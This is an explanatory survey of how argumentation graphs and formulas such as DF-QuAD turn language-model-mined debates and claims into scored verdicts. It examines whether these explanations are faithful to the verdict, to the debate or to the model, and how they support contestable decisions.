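# Argumentation frameworks as an explainable layer over neural debate analysis, and their limits

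## How a debate becomes a graph and a graph becomes a verdict

An argumentation framework is a graph of a dispute. Each node is an argument, and each arrow shows that one argument attacks or supports another. Computer scientists have used these graphs since the 1990s to work out which claims remain defensible when people disagree, and for much of that time someone had to draw the graph by hand. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have largely removed that need because they can turn a debate transcript into a graph. A fixed formula can then give the strength of each argument, given its attackers and supporters.

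The people who build these systems want an explanation as well as an answer. A language model can name the winner of a debate and give reasons in prose, but nobody can check which considerations produced its answer. With a graph, a user can point to the node or number that decided the result and dispute it. Critics object that a neural network produced both the graph and its numbers, so the graph shows the network's output but not the reasons for it. Judging that disagreement requires knowing what each part of the system does.

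### From transcript to verdict

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns raw text into a scored graph, and illustrates it with a toy debate on climate policy. The greens argue that a carbon tax reduces emissions. The conservatives answer that it raises costs for households and firms. The greens add that the revenue can fund renewable energy.

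The system first uses a language model trained to tag each stretch of text that makes an argument and leave the rest (such as who spoke and in what tone) untagged. The model's F1 score against human annotators is 0.92, where 1 would mean that it missed nothing and tagged nothing extra.

The system then takes the arguments two at a time, and a language model gives a probability to each of three labels: attack, support or unrelated. Arrows run only from later arguments to earlier ones, since speakers respond to what they have already heard. The system draws an attack arrow only if the probability of "attack" exceeds the other two combined by a set margin, and it treats support the same way. The ten test debates that Alfano and colleagues wrote average only about 320 words and ten arguments each, but ten arguments make 45 pairs to classify. They call the procedure a simple heuristic, not a final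 solution. Argument mining is the general term for finding arguments in text and the relations between them.

Each argument also needs a base score, a number between 0 and 1 that it starts with before its attackers and supporters are considered. Alfano and colleagues ask a language model for a rating, then adjust it by how predictable the argument's wording was, given the text before it. More predictable wording than average raises the score, and less predictable wording lowers it. This is an odd thing to reward, since a fresh argument can be a good one, and readers could not tell from the term "base score" that predictability is rewarded. For the toy debate, they pick illustrative values of 0.7 for the claim about emissions, 0.6 for the argument about costs and 0.8 for the one about revenue.

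The neural network is not used after this point. A gradual semantics, which is a fixed formula, computes final strengths from the graph's base scores and relations, so the same graph always gives the same result. Alfano and colleagues stop there and let users query the final strengths, for instance to find which left-wing arguments on climate are the most acceptable. Other systems produce a verdict by comparing the main claim's final strength with a threshold, such as 0.5.

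| Step | In the carbon tax debate | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Find the arguments | Three arguments | Language model |
| Label the pairs | Costs attacks emissions; revenue supports emissions | Language model, with a fixed cut-off on its probabilities |
| Assign base scores | 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 | Language model |
| Compute final strengths | Emissions claim ends at 0.76 | Fixed formula |
| Read off the verdict | Accepted, since 0.76 exceeds 0.5 | Fixed threshold |

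The figure of 0.76 comes from DF-QuAD, the most common formula in this work. It builds on an older, simpler idea that uses no numbers.

### Dung's framework: who has the last word

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to make precise the proverb "whoever has the last word laughs best." His framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Only an argument's position among the attacks matters, not what it says.

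Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands. Because C stands, B falls. B was A's only attacker, so C has defended A, and A stands too.

*Combining Textual Entailment and Argumentation Theory for Supporting Online Debates Interactions* (Cabrio and Villata, 2012) uses a debate from a website about mobile phones that has this shape. Argument A is that using a phone while driving is a public hazard. Argument B is that a phone in the car can make driving safer, because a driver stuck in traffic can ring ahead and stop hurrying. Argument C is that drivers should keep to the speed limit anyway and apologise when they arrive. Because C counters B, A survives.

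Dung's definitions generalise the reasoning. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members. To find what a cautious reasoner should accept, start with the empty set, add whatever it defends, and repeat until nothing changes. In the example, the empty set defends only C, because C has no attackers. The set containing C defends A as well. The set containing A and C defends nothing new, so the process stops. Dung calls this final set the grounded extension.

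The process can also end without accepting any argument. Dung uses a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker (so presumably a pacifist) and a Republican (so presumably not one). Each argument attacks the other and so defends itself. A cautious reasoner accepts neither, while a bolder one may accept either, but not both. Leaving the question open is sometimes the right outcome for a debate.

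### The first pipelines, before neural extraction

For years the examples in this literature were small and made up, because no program could turn ordinary prose into a graph. Elena Cabrio and Serena Villata, then at the French institute INRIA, developed one of the early methods for doing so. They took their arguments from Debatepedia, a website that collected arguments for and against positions on public issues. To relate the arguments to each other, they used textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a typical reader would infer one passage from another. They treated entailment as support and contradiction as attack, then applied Dung's rules to determine which arguments were accepted.

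The program that judged entailment measured how much two passages differed in wording, on the principle that similar passages are more likely to entail one another. It did not use a neural network. In *Natural Language Arguments*, also from 2012, Cabrio and Villata trained it on 100 pairs of arguments and tested it on 100 more about topics it had never met. It labelled 67 per cent of the test pairs correctly, against 62 per cent for a method that only counted shared words. Cabrio and Villata then applied Dung's rules to the program's graphs and to correct graphs of the same debates. The accepted and rejected arguments matched with an accuracy of 75 per cent. They noted that labelling mistakes affected the outcome, though the figures suggest that not every wrong label changes which arguments are accepted.

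The program also had an easier job than a modern system does, because only the labelling was automatic. Debatepedia's users had already written their arguments as separate entries, marked pro or con, and the researchers had decided by hand which argument answered which.

This work produced a dataset that researchers still use, which Cabrio and Villata describe in *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments* (2014). They turned each debate's title into a claim, such as "Coca can be classified as a narcotic". They treated each user's opinion as an argument, paired it with the claim or earlier opinion it responded to, and labelled the pair as attack or support. Two annotators working independently on a sample of 100 pairs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

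In *NoDE*, Cabrio and Villata combined the Debatepedia pairs with pairs from two other sources. The dataset contains 260 pairs from online debates, 80 from the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men* and 452 from the revision history of Wikipedia articles. Most of its graphs are simple, typically chains of defence like the one about mobile phones.

Cabrio and Villata went back over 320 pairs by hand to check whether support was always entailment and attack was always contradiction. In 38.4 per cent of the supports, the supporting argument gave the other some backing but did not imply it. In 28.6 per cent of the attacks, the two arguments did not contradict each other. For instance, one person may say that chewing coca is bad for health, and another may reply that it gives an energy boost. People often set such claims against each other, although they are logically compatible.

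### Why debate systems moved to supports and numbers

Dung's rules give an unsatisfying result on the carbon tax debate. Nothing attacks the argument about costs, so it is accepted, and the claim about emissions, which it attacks, is rejected. The argument about revenue makes no difference because it attacks nothing. The strength of the argument about costs doesn't matter either, because even a weak objection defeats a claim if it goes unanswered.

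Cabrio and Villata's early system recorded supports, but a support never strengthened the claim it supported. The system could either leave supports out of the calculation or use them to derive more attacks, so that an objection to a claim also counted against whatever entailed that claim.

Real conversations seem to need more than Dung's framework offers. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) argues that positive relations matter in dialogue and that people agree with arguments to varying degrees. Rago, in *A Little of That Human Touch*, cites user studies by Polberg and Hunter as evidence that people distinguish supporting a claim from defending it by attacking its attacker. Dung's framework can represent only the defence. Rago also points out that giving arguments a starting strength lets a system use information from outside the graph, such as votes on social media.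 According to *Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2022), researchers promoted graded scores from the outset as a more natural fit for online debates.

The structure that joins the two additions is the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. "Bipolar" refers to the two kinds of arrow. A QBAF has four parts:

- a set of arguments;
- an attack relation, listing which argument attacks which;
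- a support relation, listing which argument supports which, with no pair on both lists;
- a function that gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1.

Many systems also require the graph to be a tree with the main claim at its root, so that every other argument has exactly one path to the claim and there are no loops. A program can then start with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose final strength is their base score, and work towards the main claim.

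### DF-QuAD, step by step

DF-QuAD is short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) devised it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* to help people choose between options in settings such as engineering design, for example whether a building's ventilation should be controlled centrally or by the occupants. It improved on an earlier formula, QuAD, in which an option with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, but jump to a fairly high value when a single very weak supporter was added.

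DF-QuAD first combines the attackers into one number. If their final strengths are v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ, the combined attack is

**vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)**

and with no attackers it is 0. The same expression over the supporters gives the combined support, vₛ. Each extra argument closes part of the remaining distance to 1, so two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, and no number of them can go past 1. Their order makes no difference.

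The formula then moves the base score, v₀, by the gap between the two sides:

**if vₐ ≥ vₛ: final strength = v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ)**

**if vₛ > vₐ: final strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ)**

An argument loses a fraction of its initial strength when the attacks on it outweigh its support, and gains a fraction of the gap between its initial strength and the maximum when the support outweighs the attacks. If the two are equal, its strength doesn't change.

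In the carbon tax debate, each side has one argument, so the combined attack is 0.6 and the combined support is 0.8. Support exceeds attack by 0.2. The claim started at 0.7, which is 0.3 below the maximum of 1, so it gains 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and ends at 0.76.

To see how defence works in this setting, suppose someone replies to the argument about costs that the government can return the money to households, and that this reply has a strength of 0.5. The argument about costs falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Support for the emissions claim now exceeds the attack by 0.5, so the claim's strength rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. As in Dung's frameworks, attacking an attacker defends the claim, but here the effect is a matter of degree.

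More troublingly, the claim's score can change even when nobody in the debate has said anything new. Suppose the language model splits the point about costs into two arguments, one about households and one about firms, each at 0.6. The combined attack becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which now exceeds the support, and the claim drops to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.672. The formula was applied correctly both times, and the difference came entirely from where the network put its tags.

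Extreme scores have a similar effect. Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that a single argument of strength 1 saturates its side, bringing its combined strength to 1, so further arguments on that side add nothing.

The verdict also depends on the main claim's base score. Rago, Čyras and Toni show that with a base score of 0.5, both cases of the update reduce to 0.5 plus half the lead of support over attack. If the threshold is also 0.5, the verdict depends only on which side is stronger. A base score above 0.5 gives the claim an advantage. From 0.7, attack must exceed support by more than two sevenths, or about 0.29, before the claim falls below the threshold. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) allows either a neutral base score of 0.5 or a prior estimate from a model. With the prior estimate, the calculation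 includes a neural network's estimate of the answer before any arguments are counted.

DF-QuAD is one of several formulas. Alfano and colleagues apply another, Quadratic Energy, to the same three numbers and get about 0.712. Researchers continue to propose new ones, including one in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026).

### The arrival of language models

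After NoDE, the labelling task became harder and more realistic. A dataset from FBK, an Italian research institute, contains 1,907 pairs of arguments by Nixon and Kennedy from the 1960 presidential campaign, and annotators could mark a pair as unrelated. A system that works on a raw transcript needs that third label because most pairs of statements in a debate are not directly related. *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks* (2022) then combined argumentation semantics with neural networks to evaluate whole debates, at a time when most research on arguments in ordinary language rated them one by one.

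Language models later automated the steps still done by hand. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a model write its own arguments for and against a claim and score them, so no debate is needed. DF-QuAD then produces the verdict, using a threshold of 0.5 that they say they did not tune.

Later systems vary parts of this process. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains a separate model to supply the base scores and gives a verdict of "true", "false" or "uncertain". The model learns partly from the strength that the fixed formula gives the claim during training. Scores learned this way help produce the right verdict, but they may not match the scores a careful reader would give each argument on its own. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates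 with Computational Argumentation* (2026) represents the debates as QBAFs and applies DF-QuAD to them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) uses debates from the older NoDE dataset to test whether language models rank arguments as the QuAD formula does. NoDE has no base scores, so the study gives every argument 0.5.

These systems differ in how close they stay to what people said. Alfano and colleagues tag passages in the transcript. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, language-model agents generate arguments from the perspectives of selected speakers and may add reasons from the model's own knowledge. The two systems' graphs can look alike, even though those from the second may contain points that no speaker made.

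### Faithful to what?

Papers in this field often describe their explanations as faithful. In research on neural networks, the standard meaning of the word is that an explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). In a pipeline with a neural network at one end and a formula at the other, an explanation could represent more than one thing. This reference distinguishes three, using its own division.

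An explanation is *faithful to the verdict* if it shows what the verdict was computed from. The carbon tax graph, with its three base scores, meets this definition because anyone can redo the calculation from it and get 0.76.

A graph is *faithful to the debate* if it represents what the speakers argued. Even the toy example may not meet this standard. A carbon tax may well both raise costs and reduce emissions, so the first is no reason to doubt the second. The conservatives were objecting to the policy, but the graph shows them attacking a factual claim about its effect. Perhaps "attack" is still a fair label, since Cabrio and Villata found many attacks that involved no contradiction. But a conservative could reasonably complain that the graph misrepresents the objection and that the 0.76 is about a question nobody was debating.

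An explanation is *faithful to the model* if it reflects what inside the neural network caused its output. The graph contains the 0.6 given to the argument about costs, but it doesn't show why the network produced that number. In a working system, the reason might be the quality of the argument, the predictability of its wording, the speaker's party or something nobody has thought of.

An explanation can succeed in one of these respects and fail in another. A network might misread a debate badly and still produce a graph from which the formula computes the verdict without error. Or it might produce a graph that every speaker would endorse, but with base scores that depend on who was speaking. Authors can switch between the senses without noticing. Freedman and colleagues begin by complaining that language models cannot explain their outputs in a way that reflects the models' own "reasoning"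 and knowledge, which concerns faithfulness to the model. They then offer a graph from which the verdict can be calculated, which is faithfulness to the verdict.

All three differ from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but does not reflect how the program reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Argument graphs are especially exposed to this risk because they present reasons the way people like to receive them.

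Jacovi and Goldberg's account implies that asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test whether it is faithful to the model. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but the highlights would still reveal nothing about how the system works. Human judgement is, however, the natural way to check whether an explanation is faithful to the debate, because people can consult the speakers and the transcript.

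Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that when a method's inventors call it inherently interpretable, the claim still needs testing. One test they describe checks whether an explanation leads to the same decision as the system it explains. A QBAF passes automatically when the system takes its verdict from the QBAF, so the test doesn't assess the network that filled it in. Another test checks whether similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations. A network could fail this test if, for example, rewording a speech rearranged the graph but left the verdict unchanged. Such tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at certifying faithful ones, because certification would require checking an enormous range of inputs.

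For that reason, Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations will probably never be perfectly faithful to a neural network, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and which inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this measurement an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and conclusions drawn from the available proxies vary across tasks and models. Faithfulness to the debate also comes in degrees, since a graph can capture nine arguments out of ten. Only faithfulness to the verdict is a yes-or-no matter, because the fixed formula determines the verdict.

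## The case that the graph explains the verdict because it computes it

A designer can guarantee that a graph is faithful to the verdict by letting only the graph determine the verdict. Researchers at Imperial College London, including Francesca Toni, Antonio Rago and Gabriel Freedman, have built a series of systems this way.

### Rudin's argument

The Imperial group takes its main premise from Rudin's (2018) polemic about machine learning in courts and hospitals, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin objects to letting an opaque model make decisions while a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it, explains them. If the surrogate agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which ones. A surrogate that was completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original,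 so nobody would need the opaque model.

Even an explanation that matches the original model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so an imitation could use race to reproduce the predictions of a tool that does not use it.

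Rudin prefers models that people can read. One such model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS. If a 22-year-old with two prior offences asks why the model predicted an arrest, the answer is the second rule, and no further model is needed to find it.

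Freedman and colleagues quote Rudin's claim that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes." They say a QBAF is such a model and compare it to a decision tree, whose rules explain its output because they produce it.

The graph, the formula and the threshold determine the verdict, so it would be the same if a person or another network had entered the same arguments and scores. Anyone can also work out how much a change to a base score would change the claim's score. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, has neither property. The model produces both the reasoning and the answer by predicting the next word, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the reasoning.

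### How an argumentative language model checks a claim

The group's best-known system is the argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, which judges whether a claim is true. Freedman and colleagues use the language model Mixtral to illustrate it with the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain.

The system first prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one against it. The model may answer "N/A" if it can't produce a convincing argument. For Kepler, the supporting argument first cites the past controversy over his works, and the attacking argument first cites a lack of access to precise historical records. The program labels the second argument an attack because the prompt requested one, without checking that it is one. A lack of records sounds more like ignorance than evidence against a ban, but the argument still receives an attack arrow.

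The model then gives each argument a base score. A separate prompt contains the argument and the statement it addresses, and the model estimates how likely the argument is to be valid, from 0 to 100 per cent. The prompt includes instructions to consider both relevance and truth, and to give moderate figures when unsure. The supporting argument gets 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. In some versions of the system the model also scores the claim itself, and in others the claim starts at a neutral 0.5.

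DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final strength. Support exceeds attack by 0.15, so the claim gains 15 per cent of the distance between its base score and 1. Freedman and colleagues report a final strength of 0.75, so the base score must have been about 0.71. Since 0.75 is above the threshold of 0.5, the verdict is "true".

The threshold is part of the explanation, just as the arguments are. An ArgLLM classifies a claim as true only if its strength is greater than 0.5. A later system from the same group also classifies a claim as true at exactly 0.5. If a claim starts at 0.5 and its two arguments have equal scores, the two systems give opposite verdicts on the same graph.

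With one argument on each side, the tree has a depth of 1 and contains three arguments, counting the claim. At depth 2, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of the first two arguments, which makes seven in all. Suppose the supporting argument about Kepler received an attack of strength 0.6 and support of strength 0.2. Its own strength would fall from 0.85 to 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.51. If the replies to the other argument cancelled out, the attack on the claim would be 0.19 stronger than the support for it, and the claim would drop from 0.71 to about 0.58. The verdict would still be true, though only narrowly, and a reader could trace the drop to a single reply.

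That kind of tracing is practical only while the graph is small. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items, give or take two, at once, and a depth-2 ArgLLM fits within that. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public version of the tool that keeps the two-layer limit so as not to overload users. But it allows up to four supporters and four attackers for every argument, so a full tree would have 73 boxes, though every number in it would still be faithful to the verdict. For larger graphs, Freedman and colleagues suggest methods for picking out the arguments that most affected the result.

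### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Freedman and colleagues compared the accuracy of ArgLLMs with that of simpler ways of prompting the same models, since a readable system is of little use if it is usually wrong. They built three sets of 500 claims, with half the claims in each set true and half false. To write the claims, they had language models rewrite questions and answers from existing tests, then corrected the results by hand. TruthfulClaim covers popular misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim draws on medical board exams and gives background information with each claim.

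They ran seven small or cheap models available in 2024, such as Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, and ran the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims only. The table averages results across the seven models and gives GPT-4o its own row. The ArgLLM columns show the versions in which the model also scored the claim.

| Claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, depth 1 | ArgLLM, depth 2 |
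|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| StrategyClaim | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| MedClaim | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Freedman and colleagues call this performance comparable to chain of thought. That is fair for most individual models, because the gaps are a few points and a sample of 500 claims has a sampling error of about two points. But the depth-1 ArgLLM did worse than chain of thought in 17 of the 22 pairings of a model with a dataset, and better in only four. The largest gap was for GPT-3.5-turbo on medical claims, where the ArgLLM scored 0.57 and chain of thought scored 0.67. The method therefore probably reduced accuracy slightly overall, and more on medical claims. Depth-2 trees, which contain more arguments, were slightly less accurate on average than depth-1 trees.

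In pilot tests, Freedman and colleagues tried three wordings of the prompt that asks for arguments and three of the prompt that asks for scores. Rewording the scoring prompt changed average accuracy by as much as eight points, from 0.59 to 0.68, while rewording the argument prompt never changed it by more than four. Replacing DF-QuAD with another formula, quadratic energy, hardly mattered. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, accordingly treats the scoring method as pivotal to the verdict. The readable part of the system therefore provides the guarantee, but the system's accuracy depends heavily on how the network assigns the scores.

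These results are for 2024 models, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The nearest thing to an update is *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, in which Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) used two open reasoning models from 2025 to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They asked about nine treatments for each of 360 imaginary patients and compared the answers with a key that followed rules an oncologist had reviewed. With gpt-oss-20b, asking directly for a score matched the key 88 per cent of the time, and an adapted ArgLLM did so 84 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the version. With Qwen3-30B, the figures were 86 per cent for direct scoring and 82 to 86 per cent for the ArgLLM.

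Yet every version of the ArgLLM ranked the treatments by suitability better than direct scoring did, and the ranking may matter more to a doctor choosing between options. But the models had to generate three to five times as much text.

Dejl and colleagues were mainly testing a new system, ArgEval, which avoids most of that expense. It builds a general graph for each treatment from clinical guidelines, then deletes the arguments that don't apply to the patient. Its best version matched the answer key 88 per cent of the time and its worst only 44 per cent. Each general graph is used for every patient, so a flaw in the graph recurs across all of them. The explanations from every version, including the worst, were equally faithful to the verdicts, as they would be even if the arguments were scored at random.

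### Arguments from other sources

The same model usually writes and scores the arguments in an ArgLLM, which is an obvious weakness. *ART* (2026), which presents a rival method, calls this "self-affirmation bias", but credits ArgLLMs with provable properties that come from their fixed formula. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) separate the two tasks. Three small models each write a tree of arguments about the claim, a program merges the trees, and a separate model, GPT-4o mini, scores the result before DF-QuAD computes the verdict. On TruthfulClaim, MArgE had an accuracy of 0.837, compared with 0.802 for GPT-4o mini alone. On medical claims it did worse than GPT-4o mini alone, possibly because the small models had less medical knowledge than the scoring model.

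*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), from a group centred on Stuttgart and Cardiff, is closer to debate analysis because its arguments are passages that people wrote. A search program fetches five or ten passages about a claim. A language model labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and then labels how the passages relate to each other. The claim and every passage start with a strength of 0.5. The passages can support or attack each other in both directions, so the graph has loops, and the program updates the strengths repeatedly until they settle.

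On a set of public health claims, ArgRAG with GPT-4.1 mini reached an accuracy of 0.898. The same model scored 0.838 with no passages and 0.670 when it read ten retrieved passages and answered directly. The model handled conflicting text badly, and did much better when it only had to label the relations and a formula weighed the evidence. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that the graph can improve a verdict as well as explain it.

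ArgRAG also shows that the guarantee can easily fail. When the language model labels every passage irrelevant, the system asks the model directly whether the claim is true, so no graph computes or explains the verdict. Zhu and colleagues state this rule openly, but a user who had heard that ArgRAG's explanations are faithful would need to know which route produced the answer.

### What carries over to a debate

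An ArgLLM writes both sides of the argument itself, whereas a debate analyser has to recover arguments that other people made. Freedman and colleagues note that their graphs come from the language model and not from text that someone else provides.

The guarantee still holds after this change because DF-QuAD's calculation does not depend on where an argument came from. If an analyser uses DF-QuAD to compute its verdict from a graph of a parliamentary debate, that graph is as faithful to the verdict as the Kepler graph is to its own.

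The accuracy figures do not carry over to debate analysis, because every claim in the tests has a right answer and most debate motions don't. An analyser can also fail in ways that an ArgLLM cannot. It can misquote speakers and must infer every relation between arguments from what they said, whereas an ArgLLM has no speakers and requests certain arguments as attacks, so it does not have to infer those relations. ArgRAG must also infer every relation, and it treats each passage as one argument even though, as Zhu and colleagues admit, a single passage may contain several that contradict each other, which is at least as likely in a speech.

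The graph also changes shape, because an ArgLLM uses one argument on each side, while real debaters don't take equal turns. Suppose one side makes two strong points, each with a strength of 0.8, and the other makes nine weak ones at 0.3. DF-QuAD gives each side a combined strength of about 0.96, so the sides cancel out and the claim keeps its initial strength. People would disagree about whether this fairly rewards thoroughness or just rewards talking a lot, but the graph at least shows them how the result was reached.

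### How much the argument proves about the network

The argument proves that, given the graph, the formula and the threshold, nothing else in the system affects the verdict. This fully explains the step from graph to verdict, but it doesn't explain why Mixtral gave the argument about Kepler's controversial works a score of 0.85 instead of 0.4.

Rudin's premise supports the Imperial group's conclusion about that last step, but not about the whole system. The list of three rules uses a person's age, sex and number of prior offences, all of which a defendant can check against a record. A QBAF's inputs include a language model's opinion of each argument, and there is no record to check that against. Rudin also wanted readable models to replace opaque ones, whereas an ArgLLM replaces only the network's verdict with a calculation and still uses the network to write and score all the inputs.

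The group mostly stays within this limit in its statements. Freedman and colleagues say that the decision is "faithfully determined by the arguments and the argumentation semantics", and Ng and colleagues call the prediction faithful "to the generated arguments". In the 2024 paper that described how to build argument graphs from simpler neural networks, Rago wrote that he knew of no such account for the transformer, the type of network behind language models. He suggested an "argumentative wrapper" around the model as a simpler route, and that term fairly describes an ArgLLM.

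Dejl and colleagues write that the opacity of language models makes it impossible to explain their outputs faithfully, and they describe explanations from quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks (QBAFs) as faithful by construction. These claims are compatible because a formula computes the verdict from the QBAF. But a language model generates the arguments and base scores, so if the first claim is right, nobody can explain those faithfully.

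The language model writes the graph on request, although Freedman and colleagues speak of "extracting" QBAFs from it, which might suggest that the graph was already inside the network. They don't claim that the base scores match what careful people would say. They expect people to disagree so much about the strength of an argument that a comparison would mean little, and prefer to judge the scores by whether they lead to accurate verdicts.

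The Kepler example shows that explaining the verdict differs from explaining the model. Freedman and colleagues got the answer "false" from a language model both when they asked about the claim directly and when they used chain of thought. The ArgLLM's graph fully explains its own verdict of "true", but not why direct questioning produced the opposite answer.

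## The case that people need reasons they can dispute, not a view inside the network

Some researchers think it hardly matters that nobody can explain why a language model scored an argument 0.85. A person affected by a decision wants to know whether the reasons for it are good and what to do if they are not, and a diagram of the network's internal workings would help with neither.

### Treating machines as people treat each other

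In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) observe that humans are black boxes too. Nobody can watch the neurons behind a colleague's advice, so people judge it by its arguments and evidence. Cakar and Kristensson want to judge AI the same way. They add that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks have to keep up with networks that are growing more complex. They would rather have a check that works on any text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

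There is a good case for giving people reasons they can dispute. An engineer who reads in a report that a backup pump will cover a power cut can ask whether the pump runs on the same supply, and the answer doesn't depend on anything inside the author's head. But people do not judge each other on arguments alone. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies before the court has to step aside, however well she could justify her ruling, because a clever person can find good arguments for a decision made on other grounds. The comparison with humans is therefore a reason to demand arguments from AI systems, but not to rely on arguments alone.

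Cakar and Kristensson built a system in which language-model agents write a risk assessment together. A coordinator runs a panel of five to eight artificial experts, each made up of one agent that proposes ideas and one that criticises them. When the document is finished, a language model marks the claims and premises in it, and a much smaller classifier labels pairs of them as support, attack or neither. The resulting graph has no base scores. A program then looks for sets of statements that do not conflict and that counter any attacks on them, as in Dung's framework.

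Users can also supply a list of facts. The program adds each fact as a node that can attack statements in the document but cannot be attacked itself, and lists the statements under attack so that the agents can revise them. The graph determines the verdict in an argumentative language model (ArgLLM), whereas here the agents write the assessment before the graph exists. The graph can therefore be used to check their text, but it does not explain how they arrived at it.

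The published tests mostly cover individual components. On student essays, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 marked the exact boundaries of arguments with an F1 score of 0.87. On about 290 short argumentative texts with the boundaries already marked, it labelled relations with an average F1 of 0.81, and the small classifier used in the working system scored about 0.79. When that classifier reported an attack, it was right 89 per cent of the time, but it found only 70 per cent of the attacks. For a fact-checker, finding attacks matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a missed attack leaves a false statement standing without warning.

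Cakar and Kristensson offer only a demonstration of the whole system. They planted facts that contradicted statements in a risk assessment and report that the system found the contradictions, but they give no detection rate or count of false alarms. They also ran the first Obama–McCain debate of 2008 through the system and got about one attack for every four supports, compared with one for every twelve in the risk assessment. A debate should contain a higher share of attacks than a report, so the classifier is detecting a real difference, but the ratio could be right even if many of the individual attack and support links are wrong. Cakar and Kristensson report no test with the stakeholders whose trust they hope to earn.

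### What it takes to contest a decision

A person who can read the reasons for a decision may still be unable to do anything about them. Contestability means that a user can challenge part of the reasoning and the verdict responds predictably. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, already provides something similar by giving people a right to contest certain automated decisions. The OECD's principles for AI call for plain information about the logic of a decision so that people harmed by it can challenge it.

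*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a challenge requires. The system has to explain itself, the challenger has to offer grounds, and the two sides need a way to conduct the exchange. If the grounds are good, the system must be able to correct the problem.

Their example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, and counts any career break as an interruption. Suppose it refuses an applicant who took parental leave. From many popular explanation methods, she would learn that "career breaks" weighed against her. If she sees the rules themselves, she can make the better objection that the bank's definition of continuous employment penalises parents. A regulator could challenge the same definition without mentioning any particular applicant.

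Leofante and colleagues argue that argumentation suits every part of this process. A graph can serve as the explanation, and a new attack can express the grounds for a challenge. Existing methods for revising graphs can correct mistakes, and formal models of dialogue can represent the exchange. They support each point with a separate line of research, and acknowledge that combining these into a complete system would take considerable engineering. They also allow that other formal methods could help, so the "needs" in their title is too strong. The bank's rules, for example, are already contestable without being an argumentation framework.

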